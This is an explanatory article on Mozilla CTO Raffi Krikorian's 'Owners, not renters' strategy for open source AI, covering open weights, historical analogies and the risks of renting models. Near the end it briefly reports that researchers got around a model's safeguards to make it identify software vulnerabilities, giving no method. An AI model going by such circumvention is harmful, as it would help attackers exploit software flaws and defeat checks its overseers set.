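# Mozilla's "Owners, not renters" strategy for open source AI

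## What is the "Owners, not renters" post, and who is behind it?

*Owners, not renters: Mozilla's open source AI strategy* is a blog post by Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned group of organisations best known for the Firefox web browser. Krikorian warns that people are coming to rent artificial intelligence from companies that can change the terms at any time, and that users can neither control nor inspect the systems they depend on. He admits that the rented systems are winning, and that they deserve to win on ease of use. A developer can get a prototype working in minutes with a commercial AI service, while building with openly available AI means fitting together parts from dozens of separate projects. Krikorian wants Mozilla to make starting with open AI as easy as starting with a commercial service.

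He sets out five pieces of work for 2026. Mozilla will build a set of developer tools called any-suite and a marketplace for properly licensed training data. It will work with governments and companies that are adopting AI systems they can audit and govern themselves. It will fund other people's projects through investments and grants, and it will run a newsletter, meetups, developer surveys and a developer track at its festival, MozFest.

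The Mozilla blog's record dates the post to 8 January 2026 and shows an amendment the next day. It also includes the account name of Kristina Bravo, who presumably uploaded the text. The post carries Krikorian's byline, and the Mozilla author page lists it under his name. He writes in the first person and admits that he uses commercial AI services himself on late-night side projects.

### Mozilla's organisations and people

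"Mozilla" is the name of a software project that began in 1998 and of several legal entities created around it. For most of that time, the Mozilla Foundation, a charity, owned the other entities. In 2025 Mozilla's leaders created a second nonprofit, Mozilla.org, under the Foundation. In 2026 Mozilla.org gained US charitable tax status and took over the Foundation's companies and trademarks. Mozilla compares Mozilla.org's role to that of an endowment. It looks after the assets, sets long-term strategy and decides which Mozilla organizations get money. The Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's board and receives a yearly grant from the new nonprofit.

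| Organisation | What it does | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation | Makes grants and runs charitable programmes | Nabiha Syed |
| Mozilla Corporation | Makes Firefox, with over 200 million users | Anthony Enzor-DeMeo |
| MZLA Technologies | Makes the email program Thunderbird, with over 20 million daily users | Ryan Sipes |
| Mozilla.ai | Makes open source tools for developers who build with AI | John Dickerson (but see below) |
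| Mozilla Ventures | Invests in startups, more than 50 so far | Mohamed Nanabhay |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Runs a marketplace for datasets | EM Lewis-Jong |

The names come from Mozilla's wiki, and the user and startup numbers come from the Mozilla annual report published in January 2026. The wiki lists Dickerson as chief executive of Mozilla.ai, but this is doubtful because the company's leadership page in December 2026 listed a chief of staff and a vice-president of engineering but no chief executive.

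Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, ran the Foundation for 15 years, and his job now is to direct the whole group's people and money toward the same goals. Krikorian reports to him. Mozilla hired Krikorian to lead its work on trustworthy and open source AI, and called him its first chief technology officer for the entire portfolio. He had earlier run platform engineering at Twitter and the Uber centre that put the first passenger-carrying self-driving cars on the road, then was chief technology officer of the Democratic National Committee and of Emerson Collective. He had also sat on the Foundation's board since 2023.

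Neither Krikorian nor Surman runs any of the six organisations in the table, and Mozilla describes their role as coordination. Other people therefore have to keep the promises Krikorian makes in the post. Mozilla.ai is responsible for the developer tools, the Data Collective for the marketplace, Mozilla Ventures for the investments and the Foundation for the grants. Krikorian and Surman probably have the most control over Mozilla.ai, since both sit on its board.

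The post came some way into a longer change of course:

- **By June 2025** Mozilla had drawn up a strategy for 2026 to 2028, with the aim of doing for AI what it had done for the web.
- **On 29 September 2025** Mozilla announced Krikorian's appointment.
- **On 20 November 2025** Mozilla published Surman's post "Rewiring Mozilla", in which he linked to the strategy document and wrote of a "rebel alliance" gathering to build a different kind of AI.
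- **On 8 January 2026** Krikorian's post appeared.
- **On 27 January 2026** Surman took the alliance to a wider audience in an interview with the broadcaster CNBC, which PYMNTS's *Mozilla Recruits Partners to Take on AI Goliaths* summarised. Mozilla released its annual State of Mozilla report the same day.

Surman had ended his November post by promising a follow-up called "Building A LAMP Stack for AI". LAMP is short for Linux, Apache, MySQL and PHP, four free programs that together ran a large share of early websites. Krikorian's post looks like that follow-up under a different title, since it relies on the LAMP comparison and links back to Surman.

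Krikorian has since reused the title for a newsletter and for a talk on the SoCal Linux Expo programme. In October 2026, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly used it for the write-up of his conversation with Krikorian, O'Reilly's *Owners, Not Renters* (2026). Mozilla.ai has adapted the phrase to describe its products as tools "you can own, not rent". Krikorian's emphasis has also shifted. By June 2026, he was arguing that the central question in AI is owning versus renting rather than open versus closed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness* (2026).

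### Three ways for a clinic to get an assistant

To see what owning and renting mean here, suppose a clinic wants an assistant that can search its patient files. A doctor types, "When did this patient last have a kidney test, and was the result normal?" and gets an answer that points to the right page.

For this the clinic needs fairly ordinary search software and a language model. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Its developer trains it by having computers adjust those numbers repeatedly, using a huge body of text, until the model predicts text well. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. The clinic needs only inference and has no reason to train a model from scratch. It has to decide whose computers will run the model and who will hold the file.

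The quickest route is to use a closed model, which a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps on its own servers. The clinic's software finds the relevant pages and sends them with the doctor's question through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program make requests of another. The developer's computers split the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word, run the model on them and send back the answer. The clinic pays by the token. Suppose ten pages of notes come to 6,000 tokens, the answer comes to 300, and the developer charges $2 per million tokens the model reads and $10 per million it writes (invented round prices). The question then costs 1.2 cents for reading and 0.3 cents for writing, or 1.5 cents in all.

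Alternatively, the clinic can use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The clinic does not have to download them itself, because hosting firms run such models and sell access to them. Almost nothing changes for the doctor and the clinic's programmer, since the clinic still sends its pages to an outside company through an API and pays by the token. But several hosts can offer exactly the same model, and the clinic can keep a copy of it.

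The clinic can also download the weights and run the model on machines it owns or controls, which is called self-hosting. The pages then stay within its own systems, and it pays for hardware, electricity and staff time instead of tokens.

| | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model at a hosting firm | Open-weight model on the clinic's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the patient text? | The developer | The host | Nobody outside the clinic |
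| Who can change or withdraw the model? | The developer | The host, but the clinic can take the same model elsewhere | The clinic |
| Who sets the price? | The developer | Competing hosts | No price per question; the clinic bears the running costs |
| Can the clinic train the model further on its own material? | Only if the developer offers this | Yes, if the licence allows it and the host will run the result | Yes, if the licence allows it |
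| Who keeps the model running and secure? | The developer | The host | The clinic |

Self-hosting is at a disadvantage in the bottom row. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report first published in July with an introduction by Krikorian, Mozilla concedes that closed services still lead on compliance. They include built-in support for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, and commitments not to retain customers' data. A clinic that runs its own model keeps its files in-house but has to satisfy the regulator by itself, and a small clinic may reasonably prefer to pay a provider to handle compliance.

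The clinic in the middle column fits awkwardly into Krikorian's slogan, which has room only for owners and renters, because it rents its computing but could leave its provider tomorrow and keep the same model. Krikorian seems to count this as a gain. At the DLD conference in Munich, he described software that would let developers swap models much as they swap cloud providers. MediaPost's *Are We Building AI's Future on Rented Ground?* gave the reasoning as "If you can move, the landlord has less power." Much of what Mozilla offers as ownership is therefore the freedom to change providers, which is valuable and costs much less than full ownership.

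### Open weights and open source AI

Even the self-hosting clinic does not fully own its model. It has the weights, but usually not the training code or a record of the training text. If the assistant keeps getting a drug interaction wrong, the clinic can try to correct it with further training. But it cannot check whether an outdated guideline in the original training text caused the mistake, and it cannot rebuild the model without that guideline.

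This is the gap between an open-weight model and open source AI in the strict sense. The strict sense comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation that introduced the standard definition of open source software in 1998 and released a separate one for AI in October 2024. Under the Open Source Initiative definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it, all without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to release three things:

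- the parameters;
- the complete code that the developer used to train and run the system;
- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item does not require developers to release the training data itself. A developer who trained a model on private medical records, for example, only has to describe them, say where they came from and explain how they were selected and filtered. The Open Source Initiative reasons that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data.

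Mozilla endorsed this definition when it came out. Mozilla's *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* also criticized "openwashing", or marketing models as open source when they are not, and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example of a model that was only "open-ish".

Mozilla has since used the term more loosely. In *The State of Open Source AI*, "open" means that people can download the weights, unless Mozilla states otherwise. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for the report and found that none came with the data recipe the OSI asks for. (The ten criteria printed beside this finding are the OSI's older ones for software, which do not mention training data.) The report is therefore largely about models that fail the definition Mozilla endorsed. When Mozilla (2026) announced the report in July, it began by saying that "open source AI has crossed a threshold" and then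 discussed "open models" as if the two were the same.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), which draws on Mozilla's figures, observes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. It objects that without data information and code, the original developer's decisions become everyone else's defaults. It adds that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry an OSI-approved licence. A clinic can learn from such a licence what it may legally do with the weights, but not how the developer made them.

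Surman can defend his usage with a paper he co-wrote, which he presents in Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, from August 2026. The paper treats openness as a gradient, with data, code, weights and documentation each open to its own degree. This does not flatly contradict Mozilla's 2024 endorsement, in which it had already called the OSI's yes-or-no test one of several possible approaches. A gradient also describes what developers release more fairly. But it works only if the writer says each time how open a model is, because readers can't tell this from the phrase "open source AI" alone.

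The looseness also affects Krikorian's argument, which opens by objecting to systems that people "don't control, can't inspect, and didn't shape". Running an open-weight model on its own machines gives the clinic control, but only a partial ability to inspect the model, because the clinic can examine the weights but not how they were produced. Nor did the clinic shape the model, apart from any training it adds afterwards. Some models are more open. Krikorian points to a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code together.

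## What does the post argue, and does history support it?

Krikorian wrote his post as a call to action and did not set out the argument in order. Put in order, it has seven steps:

1. AI is becoming the layer through which people deal with everything else on the internet.
2. A few companies control that layer, and their data, models and products strengthen each other.
3. These closed systems are winning because developers find them easier to use.
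4. Open models are catching up in capability, so the gap that remains is in usability and integration.
5. Engineers can close that gap by making the scattered open tools fit together.
6. Once open AI is the better deal people will choose it, as they chose open systems in personal computing and on the web.
7. The defaults have not hardened yet, so the time to build is now.

Network engineers traditionally divide the work of a network into seven layers, from the signals in the cable up to applications such as email. Krikorian adds "Layer 8", in which AI agents negotiate, filter and recommend on a person's behalf. The technical term for a browser is "user agent", and he argues that browsers could block ads and protect privacy because they worked for the person using them. He asks whose interests AI agents will serve. Suppose a patient wants a physiotherapist. A search engine shows her a page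 of results, and she picks one. An AI agent may go straight to booking, and if the company behind it takes a commission from certain clinics, she has no list to check its choice against.

His evidence that this shift is under way is modest. In June he told Tech Policy Press that Google's search traffic "took a dent" without falling, and that more people seemed to leave the results page without clicking. Both observations fit his claim, but they fall far short of showing that agents will handle most of what people do online.

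That first step is therefore a forecast, as are the claims that engineers can make open AI as simple as a single API call, that people will then switch, and that the chance to change the defaults will soon pass. Anyone can check the claims about the present: who controls the popular assistants, how long a developer needs to get a prototype working, and how far open models trail closed ones.

Someone who trusts the large AI companies could accept most of the seven steps and still see no reason to act. Krikorian's reason comes from three principles in the Mozilla Manifesto, the statement of aims that has guided the organisation for almost 20 years: people should be able to shape their own experience of technology, an accessible internet depends on decentralisation and open source, and public-benefit organisations should balance the commercial ones. In June he put the first principle more vividly,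 saying "I don't want seven AGIs. I want seven billion AGIs." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person across the board.) But he doesn't expect principles to win customers. He thinks openness wins when it is cheaper, more capable and just as easy to use, and that developers choose closed services because they are short of time, not because they lack principles.

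The argument would suffer most if Krikorian were wrong about what open models can do. Mozilla can make open tools easier to use and fund others who do the same, but the post contains no plan for Mozilla to train large models itself. If closed models stay clearly better at the work people pay for, easier tools will only bring developers to a worse product faster. By June, Krikorian had taken a position that could still hold if open models stayed somewhat behind. He told Tech Policy Press that he wanted companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to keep the expensive frontier while "commodity usage" moved to open systems. Open models would then only need to be good enough for ordinary work.

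He gives four reasons for thinking that the ground is already shifting:

- Small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, have become good at specific tasks and run on hardware that organisations already own.
- Self-hosting is starting to make business sense. He cites Pinterest, which credits its move to open source AI infrastructure with saving millions of dollars.
- Governments are less willing to depend on foreign platforms for capabilities they consider strategic.
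- Consumers want AI that responds instantly, understands their context and works across their tools without tying them to one platform.

The last two help open source AI less than he suggests. A government that wants control of its supply chain could buy a closed model from a domestic company. A consumer who wants an assistant that knows her context may be happiest with a single supplier, since a company that already runs her email and calendar can connect them to its assistant more easily than an outsider.

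### The closed loop and the open stack

Krikorian fears concentration because of a feedback loop between users and training data. Suppose millions of people use a company's free assistant. When its answers miss the point, they rephrase their questions or mark the answers as bad, and the company uses those records to train its next model. The improved assistant attracts more people, who produce more records. A rival with equally good engineers doesn't have this data. If nobody challenges the loop, Krikorian expects it to produce something like AOL, the online service that dominated home internet use in the 1990s, but far more centralised. Developers would build inside the platform, on its owner's terms.

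The loop is plausible, but it seems to conflict with his claim that open models are catching up. If users' data made closed models improve faster than everyone else's, open models should be falling further behind. Both can be true if the advantage lies more in the product than in the model. A 2025 article listed on AI Frontiers' *Tim O'Reilly* page argues roughly that models are converging in performance, user data has become the new advantage, and the big technology companies are sealing it off. An assistant that has two years of someone's notes and preferences is hard to leave, even for a better model. The loop probably runs mostly through consumer products. AI companies commonly promise business customers not to train on their data, so a clinic that pays for an API adds little to the loop.

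Krikorian's alternative is an open stack with four layers. He sees a "tipping point" in each, meaning a place where common practice hasn't settled and a well-timed push could change it.

| Layer | Why it might tip | What Krikorian wants there |
|---|---|---|
| Developer interfaces | Closed APIs are the fastest route today, but developers dislike lock-in | Toolkits, guardrails and workflows that work with any supplier |
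| Data | The habit of scraping the web without asking is breaking down | Built-in records of where data came from and who consented, and data that can move between systems |
| Models | Small, specialised and multilingual models let more groups create their own | Interchangeable models that people can inspect and tune |
| Compute | He gives no sign of change and calls it "the choke point" | Hardware spread across many owners, including public clouds and idle chips |

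Compute is the weak point in Krikorian's argument. He says the remaining gap is in usability and integration, but a shortage of specialised chips is not a problem of either kind. None of his five pieces of work for 2026 deals directly with the shortage.

### Firefox against Internet Explorer

Krikorian bases much of his confidence on Mozilla's own past. He writes that Microsoft's Internet Explorer once had 95% of the browser market and that Firefox cut this to 55% "in just a few years". Surman had used the same numbers in Mozilla's November post.

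The post's figures for Internet Explorer hold up fairly well. The browser's share passed 90% in the early 2000s, and the post's 95% is towards the high end of the estimates. Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. Internet Explorer had 55% of desktop browsing in January 2010, according to StatCounter, which measures browser use by counting page views. The fall that the post says took a few years therefore took a little over five from Firefox's release.

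| Desktop share (StatCounter) | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 65% | 27% | 1% |
| January 2010 | 55% | 32% | 6% |
| January 2012 | 37% | 25% | 28% |
| January 2016 | 16% | 16% | 58% |
| September 2026 | Retired in 2022 | 6% | 66% |

Firefox deserves most of the credit for Internet Explorer's fall to 55%. In January 2010 it had about 70% of all browsing outside Internet Explorer. Firefox was then close to its peak, which Net Applications, a company that counted visitors instead of page views, put at only about 24%. Google's Chrome caused the rest of Internet Explorer's decline. Over the next two years Internet Explorer lost 18 percentage points and Firefox lost 7, while Chrome gained 22. In 2017 Andreas Gal, a former chief technology officer of Mozilla, declared Chrome the winner. Firefox's share is now about 3% when phones are included.

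Microsoft made Firefox's early success easier. It released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and then largely stopped developing it. In 2003 it said there would be no more stand-alone versions, and it stopped developing the Mac version. It didn't announce version 7 until February 2005, three months after Firefox 1.0, and didn't release it until October 2006. Meanwhile, Firefox users had tabs and a pop-up blocker. Open AI has a harder task because the leading AI companies compete hard with each other and release new models several times a year.

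Antitrust law's role is harder to judge. The US government sued Microsoft in 1998, and a 2001 settlement barred the company from punishing computer makers for promoting rival software. This may well have made Microsoft more cautious, but most people downloaded Firefox themselves, so the settlement probably did little to put it on their machines. In Europe, Microsoft began offering Windows users a choice of browsers in March 2010 because of a European Commission case. Internet Explorer's worldwide share had fallen to about 55% by then, so the European remedy can't explain the drop Krikorian describes.

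The later history of browsers gives less support to a strategy about ownership. Chrome is a proprietary product that Google builds on an open source browser, Chromium. Chromium's engine descends from one that Apple adapted from KHTML, which came from a volunteer project called KDE. In 2020 Microsoft replaced its own engine with Google's. Openly licensed code has spread to nearly every browser, but Google still has more say than anyone else over how people see the web. Open source AI could win in the same way, with open models running inside a few companies' products.

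Krikorian is aware of the problem. In the abstract of his SoCal Linux Expo talk, he promises lessons from the Firefox era "about defaults and user choice". The obvious lesson is that a product with better distribution can beat a good one. Google could advertise Chrome on its search page and put it on Android phones. Mozilla had no comparable way to distribute Firefox, and an open assistant would start with the same disadvantage.

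### Personal computers, AOL and LAMP

The personal computer is the weakest of Krikorian's analogies. Many companies could build machines compatible with IBM's, and this open hardware market beat closed rivals on price and variety. But most of those machines ran Microsoft's closed operating system, so their success gave Microsoft the power that Mozilla later had to fight. According to Activant Capital, an investment firm, Windows still has about 70% of the PC market, while Linux, the free alternative, has 4%.

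AOL and its competitor CompuServe fit his argument much better. Both sold subscribers services that the company had chosen, and both lost to a web on which anyone could publish without permission. (AOL also helped fund the open web. It bought Netscape, whose browser code Mozilla inherited, and gave the Mozilla Foundation $2 million to get started in 2003.) But Krikorian concedes that social networks and mobile platforms later became walled gardens. *Tim O'Reilly keynote* (Tamari, 2026) reports O'Reilly's view that technology alternates between open innovation and enclosure, and that people eventually escape every enclosure. Even if he is right, a business that depends on a closed service may not be able to wait that long.

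LAMP is Krikorian's model for what to build. Its four programs divide the work of running a website. Apache, the web server, runs on Linux and passes a visitor's request to a PHP script. The script looks up what it needs in a MySQL database and assembles a page, which Apache sends back.

Because all four were free, a student could use the same software as a large company, and a hosting firm could put hundreds of small sites on one cheap machine without buying licences. People who could barely program could add a few lines of PHP to an ordinary web page. Krikorian says LAMP won because it became easier to use than the commercial alternatives, but the price surely mattered at least as much. Mozilla is deliberately trying to create a similar combination for AI, whereas nobody planned LAMP. Linux dates from 1991 and the other three from 1995, and a German magazine writer coined the acronym in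 1998 for something people were already using.

In an August 2026 essay for O'Reilly Media, Tim O'Reilly credits Apache's success to its modular design. While Netscape and Microsoft raced to build every feature into their web servers, Apache's developers kept theirs small and gave it a clean way to attach extensions, so anyone could add a feature without waiting for the next release. O'Reilly exaggerates when he says that Microsoft's server had disappeared within a few years, as it stayed in wide use for much longer. Some established companies were slow to take LAMP seriously. In 2005 IBM was still saying that LAMP users needed to "grow up". Willison replied sarcastically in a blog post, *IBM*, that this must be why Friendster, an early social network, had switched from Java to PHP.

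Businesses also needed support for the free software. A bank that runs Linux wants tested updates, quick security fixes and help at any hour. Red Hat sold these services while leaving the code open. P3 Institute's *From Open Source Software to Open Source Strategy* describes how founders copied the model in other fields. They would start a project that met a need and, if it became popular, build a company around it that offered service, support and extra features. O'Reilly recalls Red Hat's founder, Bob Young, telling him, "What we really sell to our customers is control." A customer who disliked Red Hat's service could keep the software and find someone else to maintain it.

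A clinic that hosts its own model is in much the same position as the bank. Even with better developer tools, someone has to take responsibility for updates and compliance, so open AI will probably need companies like Red Hat.

O'Reilly presents another result of LAMP's success as good news, saying that open source let companies such as Google and Amazon grow up free of Microsoft's control. Facebook also began on open source software, using PHP and MySQL. Free software made it cheap to start a company, and some of the companies that started this way later came to own the platforms that others rent.

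A column quoted in Briefly's *How much will openness matter to AI?* interprets the same history less favorably for Mozilla. It argues that open source dominates when a technology becomes infrastructure that "everyone needs but no one wants to ...". Server operating systems had reached that point when Linux took over, but language models have not, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete on them. On this reading, open source should do well in the infrastructure around AI but struggle at the level of the best models.

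Linux's success has also been uneven. According to Activant, it has more than 60% of servers but only 4% of PCs. The firm concludes that customisation, control and cost favour open software, while ease of use and product quality favour closed software. Technical staff have often picked open systems for their organisations, but most people haven't picked them for themselves. Krikorian's tools are for developers, while his worry about Layer 8 is about everybody. Even if the tools succeed completely, most people could still end up talking to closed assistants. He half expects this himself. He told Tech Policy Press that "Linux kind of runs the world and then there are a bunch of iPhones", and that AI was heading for a similar mixture.

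### How AI differs from browsers and web servers

Mozilla could give Firefox to one more person for almost nothing, and the browser ran on a computer that person already owned. PHP likewise had no charge per page. But every use of an AI model requires computing that someone has to pay for. At the hypothetical price of 1.5 cents a question used earlier, a clinic whose staff ask 200 questions a day on 250 working days would pay $750 a year, and twice that if they asked twice as many. Self-hosting replaces the per-question bill with the cost of hardware.

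Agents make this worse because they may run the model dozens of times to complete one request. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Tech Policy Press that the price of a token had fallen as he expected, but that the number of tokens had exploded. His own agent, which does things like reading his calendar and logging his lunch, runs on Hermes, an open source program. Hermes is free, but the agent was costing him about $1,500 a month. He guessed that running the model on his laptop might cut this to $50, which he still considered too expensive for most users.

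Training a model is also a different kind of expense from writing a browser. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of chip time to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, which it released with open weights in 2024. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to more than $60 million, before salaries and failed experiments. The Mozilla Foundation started with $2 million from AOL, although it also inherited years of Netscape's paid work. Browsers are expensive to maintain too, but their developers can keep improving the same code for decades, while a company that wants a much better model often has to train a new one. The supply of large open models therefore depends on a fairly small number of companies and governments that can afford the training and are willing to publish the results, and any of them can stop doing so.

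Volunteers also can't improve a model the way they improve a program. When Firefox displays a page wrongly, someone can find the faulty lines and propose a correction, which another person reads and tests before it goes out in the next release. If the clinic's model misreads kidney results, no particular line contains the mistake, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers at once. Further training may correct the mistake, but no reviewer can read the new numbers, and the training may make the model worse at something else. Developers can publish small add-ons to a model's weights and merge models, but these methods are much cruder than merging two changes to a program, so two groups that have fixed different faults can't reliably combine their work.

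Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* adds that AI, unlike the early web, is developing when power in digital markets is already highly concentrated, and that the companies that shaped the era of online platforms are now at the centre of AI. This contrast is slightly overstated, since Microsoft in the late 1990s was about as dominant as any technology company has been. But Microsoft was slow to see the importance of the web, and today's largest technology companies have not overlooked AI.

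### O'Reilly's case for replaceable parts

O'Reilly has the best reply to these objections. He thinks a market stays open when people can easily swap one component for a better one. In his view, openness never depended mainly on licences, or even on volunteers being able to edit everything. In the O'Reilly Media essay, he points to Unix, the operating system on which Linux was modelled. AT&T licensed Unix as proprietary software, but programmers still developed it collaboratively because it consisted of a small core and many separate tools that worked together through standard connections. O'Reilly calls this kind of design an "architecture of participation". OpenOffice had an open licence but came as one large, tangled program, and it never attracted much of a community.

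The clinic can apply this test without training or even downloading a model. It can store its records in a standard format, keep its instructions and test questions in its own files, and use a harness that works with many models. The harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and may do. If the supplier doubles its prices, the clinic's programmer switches the harness to another model and reruns the test questions.

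Such changes take less work with shared protocols. O'Reilly's main example is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. If five applications each need to reach 20 data sources, developers may have to write 100 separate connections without a standard. With a standard, they add support for the protocol once to each application and each source, or 25 times in all. Anthropic has since handed the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which O'Reilly regards as at least a partial guarantee of its independence.

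This also partly answers the objection that nobody can edit weights collectively. Addy Osmani, who chairs an AI conference with O'Reilly, told him that almost nobody he works with changes the weights, but that they constantly rewrite the harness and its surroundings. Those surroundings are mostly code and plain text, which people can read, correct and share much as they did with Firefox. Krikorian told Tech Policy Press that a good harness makes the same model about 10 to 20% better at coding tasks, and that smaller companies can afford to build one. He gave the figure in conversation without naming a study, so it is only a rough guide.

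O'Reilly's reply preserves much of Krikorian's argument but changes what it recommends. If the parts are easy to replace, open models don't have to match closed ones now. The clinic can use a closed model this year and switch when an open one is good enough. This supports Mozilla's work on developer tools more than its enthusiasm for open models. In a separate article that O'Reilly Media reposted from his newsletter, O'Reilly has reservations about open weights as the main open source strategy. He argues that they have considerable limits if they still need expensive hardware and the architecture stays monolithic.

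However, replaceable parts may not stay replaceable. O'Reilly cites the developer Drew Breunig's warning that each new version of the leading models moves more of a product's behaviour out of layers that outsiders can edit and into the weights. A harness tuned for one model may also work less well with another, so switching models can take weeks of testing even when it looks like a one-line change in a settings file.

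People may still invent better ways to share what they build. In *Reclaiming our Freedom in the AI Era*, O'Reilly (2026) points out that early open source developers also lacked ways of sharing, and mentions `patch`, a small program Larry Wall wrote for applying other people's changes to a copy of the source code. AI has no accepted equivalent. According to Tamari, O'Reilly told an audience on 2 December that we don't yet know what the "unit of sharing" in AI is. A LAMP stack for AI is hard to plan without knowing what its contributors would exchange.

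O'Reilly (2026) makes a larger concession in another essay, *Human-Pilled*. He accepts the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general methods that use more computing power keep beating methods built on human expertise. "Brute force wins out in the end", O'Reilly writes. If that applies to harnesses, much of what developers now build around models will become unnecessary as the models learn to do the same work, and the companies with the most computing power will supply more of the finished product. The clinic would still have its patient records and its rules about who may see them, which no supplier can train into a model for everyone. Its freedom to leave would depend on keeping them in a form that a competitor's assistant could use.

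## What can go wrong for people who rent their AI?

Krikorian warns that companies renting out AI can change the terms at any time, but his post gives no example. Two large examples came within six months. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ended a cheap and popular way of using them. In June a US government order led it to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

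### The end of flat-rate agents

Anthropic sells Claude to individuals by monthly subscription and to programmers by the token. Until April, subscribers could use their plans with outside agent software such as OpenClaw, an open source harness that lets a model use someone's email, files and calendar. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* reports that Anthropic then emailed subscribers to say that from 4 April their limits would no longer cover "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". They could still run OpenClaw on Claude but had to pay separately for what they used.

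The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of users faced increases of up to 50 times what they had been paying, which would turn a $20 monthly plan into a $1,000 bill. Most people presumably paid much less or quit, but a bill that size is plausible, since Krikorian's own agent was costing him $1,500 a month. Anthropic softened the change with a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, according to The Decoder.

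Anthropic said the reason was capacity, telling customers that "these tools put an outsized strain on our systems". This is believable, because a flat price works when most subscribers ask only a few questions, whereas an agent may call the model day and night. OpenClaw's creator called the decision a betrayal of open source developers, although by then he had joined OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Anthropic may also have had another motive, because its own agent software stayed inside the subscription and now looked much cheaper than OpenClaw.

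These users owned the harness and rented only the model. When they lost a good price on one model, they kept the harness, with its settings and stored notes, and could connect it to another company's model. This is roughly how O'Reilly's replaceable parts should work.

### Nearly three weeks without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners, who used it to find software flaws for defence. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees.

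It did not cover Americans. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

| Customers | What they lost | When it came back |
|---|---|---|
| The public and ordinary businesses | Fable 5 | From 1 July |
| Selected US organisations | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Some early testers of Mythos Preview, an older version | Nothing | |
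| Users of Anthropic's other models | Nothing | |

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Cisco, the American network equipment company, confirmed that it still had access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, but Outlook Business reports that ENISA was invited and never received access.

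The practical damage was probably modest. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and tech customers, but Fable had been on sale for only three days, and customers could use the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. If the government had issued the same order against a model that hospitals had relied on for a year, the consequences could have been much worse.

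The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

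The government's legal authority was also shaky. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department cited two provisions:

- a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela;
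- a section of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The regulation is a poor fit for the order, which applied to foreigners from every country. A more basic question is whether using Fable counts as an export at all. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it, but only if the foreigner receives the technology itself. Fable users get answers to their prompts and never see the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but the rules don't count a program's machine-readable form as released technology just because someone might laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. A customer sued on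 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

Fable came back on different terms. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it admitted that the filter would also block more harmless requests during routine coding. Subscribers could use up to half their weekly limits on Fable until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Anthropic had also agreed to report any "malicious activity" it found to the government, according to 9to5Mac. It was already keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks on the safeguards. A clinic that had chosen a closed supplier because it promised not to keep patient data would have had to stay on an older model or accept the new policy.

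The AI provider also objected to the suspension, unlike the landlord in Krikorian's metaphor, who changes the terms. In *Mozilla President*, an opinion article for Fortune, Surman (2026) cited the suspension in arguing for open source, writing that it had "unnerved governments and companies around the world". Mozilla had its own reason to pay attention, because its Firefox team was among the early users of Mythos.

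A downloaded model would have kept working despite the order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain a file once people around the world have copies. This protects existing copies but doesn't guarantee a next version. The legal case for restricting unpublished weights may also be stronger than the case for restricting access to a hosted model, because handing over the weights looks much more like an export than answering a prompt does.

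### When a company retires a model

Most withdrawals of AI models don't involve a government. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app, though many people had been talking to that model every day. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown fond of its manner. They complained loudly, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from the app again in February 2026.

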